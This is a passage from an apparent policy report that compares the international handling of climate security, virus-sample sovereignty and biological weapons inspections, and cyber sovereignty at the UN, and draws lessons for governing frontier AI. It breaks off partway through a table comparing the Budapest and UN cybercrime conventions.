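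The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) contains both countries' reasons. Russia's ambassador said that a general link between climate and security would distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts, and that peacekeepers with a little training were not qualified to judge the effects of climate change. The ambassador also called the resolution a "ticking time bomb" that could put almost any government on the Council's agenda and justify interference in its affairs, since warming affects every country.

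India's ambassador objected mainly to the Security Council as the venue. The Council could make decisions without most developing countries, and several of its members had contributed heavily to climate change through past emissions. India suspected that rich countries wanted to avoid the climate talks, where they had fallen well short of their funding promises. It listed its own climate targets, including net-zero emissions by 2070, to show that it did not oppose climate action. Russia and India both preferred a resolution limited to the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

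Russia exports a lot of oil and gas, so it had other reasons to keep the Council away from the subject. But the Quincy Institute's *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* (2022) considered some of the objections valid, especially those about representation and coercive intervention. Kenya voted for the resolution but shared some of India's suspicion. Its ambassador pointed out that some of the strongest supporters had helped weaken earlier commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month before, and asked what they could promise in New York that they could not promise in Glasgow.

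The argument about representation had a weakness, since many of the 113 sponsors asking the Council to act were developing countries and small islands. But by taking the issue to a body with vetoes, they also gave one country the power to stop them.

### Did security language produce policy?

Treating climate change as a security matter did not produce emergency measures to cut emissions. Oels found no sign of the extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures that securitization theory predicts. Fuzuo Wu, a researcher at the University of Salford, concluded that the attempt to securitize climate change at the Council had failed and not changed policy there.

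Security organisations also changed their practices in smaller ways. Oels describes armed forces adopting disaster management and defence planners using climate scenarios, and calls this the "climatization" of the security field. The UN Security Council had already mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions on particular places. One from 2017 recognised that drought and land degradation, among other factors, affected stability around Lake Chad. The peace researchers Krampe and de Coning expected the veto to delay formal recognition of climate security by only "another year or two". *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers, 2026) reports that climate security still has no formal mandate of its own but is now part of 11 missions.

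Support has also shifted between countries. The United States voted for the resolution in 2021. According to a UN summary of a Council meeting in November 2025, however, its representative wanted the UN to go "back to basics", while China's accepted discussion of climate and conflict case by case. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) now sees American opposition as a bigger obstacle than Chinese opposition. The American position changed under different presidents while the security framing stayed the same, which suggests that the framing had limited influence on a government that didn't want to act.

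### Conflict and migration before slow losses

Security language directed attention to some harms more than others. In 2007 a group of retired American generals and admirals called for emission cuts and for forces that could intervene in states overwhelmed by climate change, where they feared terrorism might grow. A 2008 EU report proposed better early warning of mass migration and violent conflict. Oels argues that insecurity in poorer countries became relevant to policy only when it mattered to the security of richer ones.

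The evidence that warming causes wars was weak when governments took up this argument. One research team found a correlation between higher temperatures and civil wars in Africa, but another researcher tested 11 statistical models and found no significant effect. In 2012, Oels judged that the question was still open.

The evidence for slower losses, such as rising seas and salty drinking water, was much better. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares* quotes a UN report's statement that "the collapse of habitability has already begun" on low-lying islands. Another five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise, which scientists expect by 2050, could double flooding across the tropical Pacific and the Indian Ocean. Armies can do little about such flooding. The *CSM 2025 Progress Report* (2026), from the UN's Climate Security Mechanism, found that climate finance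 and related support still did not reach many of the communities most at risk.

Small islands used security language themselves. In 2009 Pacific states persuaded the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, to request a report on climate change and security, according to Climate Diplomacy. More recently they and their allies have also relied on legal duties. The International Court of Justice gave an opinion in 2025 that states must prevent activities that cause environmental harm, and most countries then backed a General Assembly resolution on those duties despite an American campaign against it (Firmin (2026), *UN Climate Resolution*). In September 2026 the Assembly pledged to help countries threatened by rising seas (Gearino (2026), *Climate Crisis Is No Longer a ‘Distant Warning,’ UN Leader Says*). The court's opinion and the Assembly's resolutions cannot force a country to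 cut its emissions, but they address the harm the islands complained of.

### From Kyoto's limits to national pledges

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set legally binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, which governments negotiated for each country. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the difference in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Kyoto's strictest rules therefore applied to too few countries, and those countries could leave.

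The Paris Agreement works the other way round. All members share a goal, to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each decides what it will contribute:

1. Every five years a government submits a "nationally determined contribution" (NDC), its own plan for cutting emissions. Each plan is supposed to be more ambitious than the one before.
2. The government reports on its emissions and its progress in a common format.
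3. Every five years all members take stock of their collective progress, which is meant to inform the next round of plans.

Governments have a legal duty to submit a plan but not to achieve it. The committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone.

This freedom helped bring in nearly every country, including China and India. The United States has been the main exception. It left for the second time in January 2026, which would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

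The drawback is that national plans do not add up to the shared goal. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries fully meet their latest pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The table gives UNEP's estimates of the cuts in global emissions from 2025 levels, taken from the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

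| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New national pledges, if countries meet them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it | 18% | 45% |

Only about two thirds of countries had submitted new plans. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, adds that countries on track to meet their pledges typically set targets weaker than current trends would deliver anyway. When each government sets its own target, a high rate of compliance may therefore be weak evidence of effort.

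The gap does not prove that national pledges were a mistake. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was between 3°C and 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Global emissions grew by about 0.8% a year over the past decade, less than half the earlier rate. Cheaper solar and wind power explain part of this slowdown, but nobody can say how large a part without rerunning the period with binding limits. A strict treaty would probably not have kept the same members, since Kyoto's limits had already driven some large emitters away.

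Recent progress is less encouraging. In 2025 UNEP projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries fully met their pledges, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*. UNEP sometimes changes its methods, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that pledges have weakened. The independent Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also projects 2.6°C under countries' 2030 and 2035 targets, and concludes that overall progress has stalled for five years.

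### Energy security after 2022

Those five years include the energy crisis that followed the invasion of Ukraine. Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's imported gas in 2021 and cut most of its pipeline deliveries during 2022. This gave European governments a new reason, unrelated to the climate, to replace fossil fuels.

In December 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, EU member states used an emergency power to speed up permits for renewable energy, without a vote in the European Parliament. This came closer to an exceptional measure than anything the UN Security Council had done about climate change. The EU also raised its binding 2030 target for renewable energy from 32% of consumption to 42.5%. However, the European Commission had already proposed 40% in July 2021, before the invasion, so worries about Russia explain only a small part of the increase.

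The same worries led to investment in fossil fuels. Germany temporarily brought coal plants back into service, and coal power in the EU rose in 2022 before falling sharply in 2023. Germany also opened its first terminal for importing liquefied natural gas within a year of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and such terminals can operate for decades.

Countries with their own fossil fuels had less reason to choose low-carbon energy. After power shortages in 2021, China approved more new coal plants in 2022 than in any year since 2015, while also building more solar power than any other country. In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency and ordered officials to help domestic energy production. The order's definition of energy included oil, gas, coal and hydropower but left out wind and solar.

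Energy security helped the climate mostly where the cheapest way to reduce dependence was also low in carbon. A country that imports gas can reduce both its dependence and its emissions by building wind farms, but a country with large coal reserves can also become more independent by mining more coal. The global effects of pursuing energy security are hard to separate from those of falling prices and existing climate policy. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that the world would invest about $1.7 trillion in clean energy that year, compared with about $1 trillion in fossil fuels. Emissions from fossil fuels still rose by between 0.4% and 1.1% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

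During the UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, American military actions raised new anxieties as well as hopes of a faster move away from fossil fuels (Berwyn, 2026, *United Nations Climate Talks in Bonn Marked by ‘Sidestepping and Stalling’*).

### What the climate case suggests for AI

The European gas crisis fits the two-by-two table's prediction for supply cut-offs. The threat came from an identifiable foreign state, Russia, and Europe could do a great deal to protect itself, so governments found money and made binding rules within months. Warming itself falls in the same cell as loss of control, where the table predicts the weakest uptake. That prediction is too pessimistic for climate change. Governments measure it in detail and some regulate it by law, although many began this work long before they saw energy as a sovereignty issue.

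A wind farm reduces both emissions and dependence on imported fuel, but few AI policies reduce both risk and dependence. A domestic data centre makes a country less dependent without making the models it runs safer. The nearest equivalent to the wind farm is probably a public testing institute, which can examine both foreign and domestic models. Countries with leading AI companies may behave more like coal-producing countries and protect the domestic product in the name of independence.

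India's 2021 objection is also likely to be raised again. At Evian, the G7 discussed common standards among democracies, an approach that is faster but leaves most countries out, as the Security Council's did. Countries outside such a group may reject its rules even if they agree about the danger.

The Seoul commitments resemble national climate pledges, except that companies rather than governments choose their own limits. A company can set a threshold it never expects to reach, just as a country can promise an emissions cut that would have happened anyway. UNEP can add up climate pledges and compare the total with a temperature goal, but nobody can do the same for AI safety frameworks, because they have no common unit and governments have not agreed on a level of risk to stay below.

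Emissions are also easier to measure than AI capability. UNEP put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 5.5 billion. That margin was too wide to tell whether emissions had risen or fallen since 2024, but even the low end of the range was far too high. By contrast, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber abilities by about 40%, to 4.7 months, over one winter.

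Carbon dioxide accumulates slowly and fairly predictably. Five more years at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a late agreement is still worth having, and a five-year cycle of pledges is slow but workable. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 7,000-fold between rounds of pledges. The trend may not last that long, but rules for AI would still need review at least every year.

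A small country that ignores the Paris Agreement adds little to global warming, but one developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can put everyone at risk. Weak promises from 190 governments would therefore do less for AI safety than for the climate. However, only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so a binding limit on those models would need far fewer signatories than the Kyoto Protocol did.

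## What happened when countries claimed sovereignty over viruses?

In 2007, Indonesia demanded a fairer share of the world's vaccines. It stopped sending the World Health Organization (WHO) samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more people there than in any other country, and claimed the samples as its sovereign property. Other governments badly needed them, which gave Indonesia more bargaining power than small island states had in the climate talks. The dispute led to an agreement on pandemic influenza that still operates, and governments are now trying to negotiate a similar one for other diseases.

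### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

WHO has coordinated a worldwide network of influenza laboratories since 1952, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. Scientists in the network use virus samples to track how influenza evolves, check for drug resistance and prepare the strains from which companies make vaccines. No treaty obliged countries to send samples. Hampton (2023) explains in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* that people customarily treated samples as "common pool resources" that anyone could use.

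Indonesian officials, including the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, gave their account in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). Foreign scientists, they wrote, had presented findings about Indonesian viruses without asking or telling the government. Late in 2006, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from one of these viruses. According to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), the officials cited WHO's own 2005 guidance, which required its laboratories to get the supplying country's permission before passing viruses outside the network.

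Indonesia's main complaint was that it supplied viruses for free and could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them. Vaccines were also scarce. As an Indonesian official complained in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007), manufacturers could supply only a small fraction of the world's population.

Indonesia based its legal argument on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Many developing countries had wanted the treaty because foreign companies were profiting from their plants and animals without paying. It gives each government control over access to the genetic resources in its territory, so outsiders need the government's prior informed consent and have to agree on terms with it. The treaty's definition of genetic material includes microbes.

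The law professor David Fidler examined this argument in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008). He found it plausible that Indonesia had no legal duty to share virus samples, but thought the biodiversity treaty was a poor fit. The treaty exists to help countries conserve their biological resources and benefit from them, but H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and the government was trying to get rid of it.

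The American delegation to WHO argued that countries had to share samples "without preconditions" under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on disease outbreaks. The revised regulations, which took effect in June 2007, require governments to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous events, but Indonesia replied that a sample is not information.

Neither side had much interest in a definitive legal ruling, according to Fidler, and Indonesia had the viruses. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, asked for a fairer system and recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Indonesia sent some samples that September but had still shared only a few by May 2008, according to CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008).

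### The influenza bargain of 2011

After four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. They promised to share viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". It works in four steps:

1. A country's influenza laboratory sends samples of any influenza virus that could cause a pandemic to a WHO laboratory of the country's choice. According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011), the country thereby consents to others receiving and using the samples under standard contracts.
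2. An online system tracks the samples in real time as they move into, through and out of the network (People's Health Movement (2018)).
3. A company or research institution outside the network that wants a sample signs a contract with WHO. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two of six commitments. They can, for example, donate at least 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate the percentage within a range of 5% to 20%.
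4. Companies that use the network also pay WHO a yearly contribution. WHO spends it on preparing countries for a pandemic, responding to one and running the framework, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025), a progress report.

The framework doesn't legally bind governments, but the contracts bind the companies, as Wageningen University & Research's *PIP Framework* explains. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that companies have paid $350 million and that WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with recipients of samples. WHO has used the money to support 86 countries and has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

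These figures are modest. The payments average about $23 million a year, and 11% of production would leave most of the vaccine to the countries that can pay the most. The vaccine promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The framework did not apply to COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus.

Technology has also opened a gap in the framework. Scientists can now email a virus's genetic sequence, and a company may be able to design a vaccine from it without a physical sample. In 2018 WHO's members still had not decided whether the framework should cover sequences or seasonal influenza, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Asked To Speed Up Exploration Of Including Flu Virus Information*.

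### Extending the bargain to other diseases

The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, added detailed rules on consent and benefit-sharing to the biodiversity treaty. Some countries apply such rules to viruses and bacteria, a practice known as viral sovereignty. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* uses the 2016 Zika outbreak to show how this practice can weaken surveillance. Brazil's access laws made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples. The virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves, and Brazil lost its bargaining power.

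COVID-19 made unequal access to vaccines a much bigger issue, because rich countries bought most of the early doses. On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. Under it, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and Chronicle.lu's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* notes that the agreement cannot come into effect without it. They missed their deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Two models were on the table in July, which Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares:

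- African countries proposed a "federated" model, in which the countries that supply viruses keep control of samples and raw data. According to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, a manufacturer would need a data agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.
- The EU proposed a "hybrid" model, which would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer several kinds of access.

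Both models include binding contracts, but governments disagree about when obligations should begin. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would link access to benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries argued that full obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow it, burden small companies and drive scientists to get data elsewhere.

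The September round ended without consensus even on basic questions, such as how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Negotiators met again in November and, on the last day of the meeting, 13 November, reaffirmed that they wanted to finish the annex for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). As of December 2026, the annex is unfinished and the Pandemic Agreement is not in force.

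### The United States rejects new health rules

Rich countries also invoke sovereignty over health. In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations to improve outbreak detection and access to medical products and financing, as The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) describes. The amendments also added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency".

In July 2025 the US secretaries of state and health, Marco Rubio and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rejected the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty. They argued that vague wording could give WHO influence over domestic health policy. This fear has little legal basis, since WHO can recommend measures such as travel restrictions but cannot impose them. The United States had already announced that it would leave WHO, and did so in January 2026.

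In 2007 American officials told Indonesia that the same regulations required it to hand over its viruses. The two positions are legally compatible, because a country can keep its existing duties and refuse new ones. But in both disputes a government defended sovereignty when the rules would have constrained its own choices. The American withdrawal also takes a country with several of the largest vaccine makers out of the annex negotiations.

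### Which biological risks gained rules?

Unequal access to vaccines led countries to claim sovereignty over viruses, and the most detailed rules that resulted address that risk. The table compares it with three other risks as of December 2026.

| Risk | Main international rules | How anyone checks or enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to vaccines | Binding company contracts for pandemic influenza; an unfinished annex for other diseases | Arbitration under the influenza contracts |
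| Delays in warning | Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a dangerous event | WHO can ask questions but cannot punish anyone |
| Laboratory accidents | Mostly guidelines and national standards | No routine international inspections |
| Engineered pathogens | A ban on biological weapons | No routine international inspections |

The duty to warn WHO quickly is weak because governments have good reasons to wait. According to *Data, disease and diplomacy*, they may lose trade and don't want people to blame their country for a pandemic. A promise of vaccines could make sharing more attractive, but it may not make up for those losses.

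The standard influenza contract has one sentence on laboratory safety, which requires companies to follow WHO guidelines and national standards. This gives others little means of checking, as the aftermath of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows. *Challenges to biobanking in LMICs during COVID-19* reports that more than 50,000 samples were shipped to laboratories around the world without authorisation from the affected states. WHO later tried to list the remaining samples, but some countries, mostly rich ones, refused to cooperate. Researchers in Sierra Leone, Guinea and Liberia lost access to samples from their own patients, and nobody had a full list of where potentially infectious material was.

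A 2004 draft of the International Health Regulations would have required states to give samples to WHO after a suspected intentional release, but Fidler notes that the final text left this requirement out.

The pattern roughly fits the two-by-two table of AI risks. Identifiable foreign companies were behind unequal vaccine access, and Indonesia could act alone by keeping its samples, although it still needed others to supply vaccines. A laboratory accident abroad has no obvious culprit beforehand, and no country can prevent it alone. However, laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens were already weakly regulated before Indonesia acted, so its claim may not have pushed them off the agenda.

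### Why the biological weapons talks failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's role until 1992.

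From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to check that members obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare certain laboratories and factories, let international staff visit some of these sites at random, and accept investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection was serious because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. Supporters thought the risk of an inspection would still deter some cheating and make secret programmes harder to run.

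The second objection looked different after September 2001, when *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a CIA copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered the work defensive and legal, but such work can look like a weapons programme from outside, and the secrecy that protected it stopped other countries from checking whether it was defensive. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed in that form.

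American resistance was one problem, but several other governments had also tried to weaken the inspections or wanted export controls relaxed in return. Sovereignty does not always rule out inspections. The United States accepted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Chemical weapons usually require larger plants and more material than biological weapons, so inspectors have a better chance of finding evidence.

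### Did sovereignty slow surveillance or make it fairer?

Critics of Indonesia thought that its refusal to share H5N1 samples put everyone in danger. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls it "distressing and potentially dangerous". For more than a year, scientists had few samples from the country with the most deaths. A dangerous mutation there could have gone unnoticed, and vaccine developers had less material. Others feared that countries would calculate what a virus was worth before helping to contain it, and the Zika case suggests that this fear was reasonable.

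*Justice in Global Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (Krishnamurthy and Herder, 2013) credits the refusal with starting the negotiations that led to the 2011 framework. Experts had recognised the vaccine shortage before 2007, but poorer countries had no way to make richer ones deal with it. Many developing countries still see fairness as a condition for sharing. At the November 2026 talks, Pakistan's delegate argued that countries will share "rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan).

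For influenza, the evidence favours the second reading, since governments reached a bargain only after Indonesia had disrupted the old system. It doesn't prove that sharing would otherwise have collapsed, because most countries kept sending viruses without any guarantee of vaccines. The world was lucky that H5N1 did not start a pandemic while Indonesia was withholding samples.

The choice of frame mattered less than what each side offered. American officials appealed to everyone's safety, but they were asking Indonesia to give up its main source of leverage for little in return. Irwin warns in *Indonesia and Global Health Diplomacy* that calling health a security issue can itself make countries protectionist. Bargaining over access and benefits has also caused problems, because since 2025 that dispute has held up an agreement that covers much more.

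### What carries over to access to AI

Most countries that want access to frontier AI are in a weaker position than Indonesia was, because they need the dangerous technology and the United States controls much of the supply. A few have something to withhold, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines or access to the EU's large market. But leverage can disappear quickly, as Brazil's did when Zika reached Puerto Rico. An American developer also loses some leverage whenever someone publishes a comparable open-weight model.

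The most useful part of the influenza framework is probably its timing, because WHO signs contracts with companies before a pandemic, when nobody knows which countries will need vaccines most. At Evian, governments discussed access for "trusted partners" after losing access to Anthropic's models. Governments could negotiate access before the next cut-off, but a contract with a company doesn't bind that company's government. In 2021 India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccines that an international programme for poorer countries had ordered from an Indian manufacturer. An American export order could override an AI contract in the same way.

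A fixed share of vaccine production is harder to copy for AI, because millions of people can use the same model while each vaccine dose serves only one person. Computing power does run short, so a promise to reserve 10% of it for poorer countries would be a closer equivalent.

Model weights are more like a genetic sequence than a test tube of virus. WHO can track the test tube, but anyone who has a sequence or a set of weights can copy it without leaving a record. Negotiators have spent more than a year working on how to govern samples and sequences together, which suggests that setting up a system for tracking dangerous models would be difficult too.

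An access bargain for AI could also leave out safety, as the influenza contracts largely did, unless negotiators write safety duties into it from the beginning. Checking compliance with those duties would raise the objections of 2001 again, because AI companies have trade secrets and armies use AI for secret work. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which inspectors could find much more easily than a small biological laboratory, but a copy of the trained model is far easier to hide.

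## What happened when cybersecurity became a question of state sovereignty?

Governments have argued about computer network security for almost thirty years, largely because they disagree about what needs protecting. The United States and its allies mostly want to protect networks and data from criminals and spies. Russia, China and several of their neighbours prefer the term "information security", which covers those threats and also information that might weaken a government. The dispute is a useful comparison for AI because many of the same governments again mean different things by words such as "safety" and "security".

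### Protecting networks or protecting the state

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a ransomware attack on a hospital is a security problem. A foreign news site that accuses a president of corruption is a security problem only for those who count harmful information as a threat, since every computer still works and the article may be true. Officials need software updates, backups and help from foreign police to protect networks, but to protect the state from information they need power over websites and cross-border data.

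The narrower idea of security came from computer science. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes a 1991 American report that defined security as protecting data from "unwanted disclosure, modification, or destruction" and safeguarding the systems themselves. Computers can also cause harm without an attacker. In June 2007, 20,000 Danes did not get their medication because a server that passed prescriptions to pharmacies broke down.

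A broken server rarely interests a minister until someone connects it to the economy, the nation or the state. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore describe cybersecurity as computer security plus securitization, and find three ways of talking that are especially common in the field:

- Hypersecuritization means warning of a chain of disasters that happen almost at once. For a 1996 exercise, the think tank RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks, viruses crashing planes and trains, and power failures at airbases. Nothing like this had happened, so people borrowed from history and warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".
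- Everyday security practices connect such scenarios to familiar experiences, such as credit card fraud. They make each computer user a partner in national security but also a possible danger, because attackers can take over a careless person's computer.
- Technification means presenting an issue as one for technical experts. It can hide political choices, such as how much surveillance to allow.

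In April and May 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's president, parliament, news media and two largest banks with traffic. The government had just moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, which angered many ethnic Russians. Estonian officials spoke of terrorism and a threat to national independence, and *The New York Times* called the attacks the first real war in cyberspace.

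NATO sent experts and later backed a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, but it did not treat the cyberattacks on Estonia as a military attack on a member. Nobody could trace them to the Russian government, and they had not reached the systems that run electricity or traffic. Hansen and Nissenbaum count NATO's response as a partial success for the Estonian officials. They also note that calling the hackers terrorists left little room to discuss what the Russian-speaking minority was angry about.

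### From Russia's 1998 resolution to cyber sovereignty

Russia brought information security to the UN General Assembly in a 1998 resolution. A year later it proposed principles and a list of threats, including the "use of information to undermine the political, economic and social system of other States". *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) connects this policy with Vladislav Sherstyuk, a former KGB officer who ran Russia's electronic intelligence agency.

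The principles made little progress at the UN, so Russia pursued them in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which it had founded with China and four Central Asian states. Its members signed an agreement on information security in 2009. In 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct, and all six founding members submitted a revised version in 2015.

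Both drafts gave states the sovereign right to decide internet policy. The United States and its allies wanted companies, engineers and civil society to share that authority. The 2011 draft made online rights subject to national law, which critics could easily attack. In 2015 the sponsors cited an international human rights treaty instead, but they mainly quoted its passage on when governments may restrict free expression and left out privacy.

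China has defined cyber sovereignty to mean that a state has jurisdiction over the infrastructure and online activity in its territory, that it makes internet policy to suit its own conditions, and that no other country may use the internet to interfere in its affairs. In Krasner's terms, this combines domestic and Westphalian sovereignty. McKune thinks the code's sponsors hoped to reinterpret human rights law to permit the censorship they already practised.

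Many Western governments dismissed the code as an attempt to justify state control of online content, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*. But its sponsors also complained that dominant states could exploit their control of technology supply chains. That complaint became more persuasive in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. European officials now make a similar complaint about dependence on American cloud and AI companies, but they don't want China's system of censorship.

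### What the UN's experts agreed, and where they stopped

In 2013 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a text that contained something each side wanted. They agreed that international law applies online, and that state sovereignty does too, including a state's jurisdiction over infrastructure in its territory. They added that security had to go "hand-in-hand" with human rights.

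The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) went further, recommending 11 voluntary norms agreed on by experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Among other things, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks, or harm other countries' computer emergency response teams. They should also protect supply chains and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

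The norms had no enforcement mechanism. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

The next group failed in June 2017. Its members could not agree on a paragraph about how international law applies, according to Lawfare, and Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed points:

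- Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act.
- Self-defence is the right to use force against an armed attack.
- International humanitarian law sets limits on how states fight, such as the duty to spare civilians.

*Back to Square One?*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-backed centre in Tallinn, reports that Russia, China and Cuba opposed the draft text. Some opponents said it would militarise cyberspace. The Cipher Brief reported a more practical worry, that the United States would use it to justify retaliation. Chinese officials also said privately that they were reluctant to settle the law while their own cyber capabilities lagged. The American expert, Michele Markoff, had wanted clear statements on these issues and thought the draft fell short.

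The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017) gives two explanations for the failure. Either the experts had agreed on about 95% of the report and Cuba blocked it at the last minute, or their positions had always been incompatible. The Chinese officials' explanation supports the second, but it suggests that they objected to the balance of power as well as to the American definition of security.

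### A permanent forum with no new rules yet

After 2017 the UN ran both a working group for all members, which Russia had proposed, and another expert group, which the United States supported. Both produced agreed reports in 2021. A second working group finished on 11 July 2025 with a consensus to create the UN's first "permanent mechanism" on cybersecurity (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*).

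The mandate of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less expertise. The mechanism meets every year, with a review every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. Its organisational session in March 2026 ended without an agreed agenda after Iran and Russia asked for changes (Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*).

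Delegates adopted the agenda when they met again in July. They discussed ransomware, undersea cables and AI. Several countries said AI helped attackers find flaws faster and let people with fewer resources carry out attacks. Some states wanted to leave AI governance to other UN bodies, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. States also disagreed over objections that had kept several outside organisations from taking part.

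At the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The EU preferred to carry out existing measures first (CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026)). Global Partners Digital (2026) had warned in April that requiring unanimity could paralyse the mechanism. The mechanism has produced no new norms so far. Two thematic groups on critical infrastructure are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

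### Two conventions on cybercrime

States have had binding law on police cooperation for longer. The Council of Europe adopted the Budapest Convention in 2001, and countries as varied as the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines have joined. Russia helped prepare it but never signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russian representatives thought one article infringed their country's sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the convention's committee, thinks they misread the article.

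Russia wrote its own draft treaty and presented it in 2016 at a forum for security chiefs sponsored by its security service, the FSB. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2019 to negotiate a treaty. Negotiators dropped the political offences Russia wanted, such as extremism and subversion, before the Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024.

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
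| Offences | Hacking, computer fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | Hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, sharing intimate images without consent |
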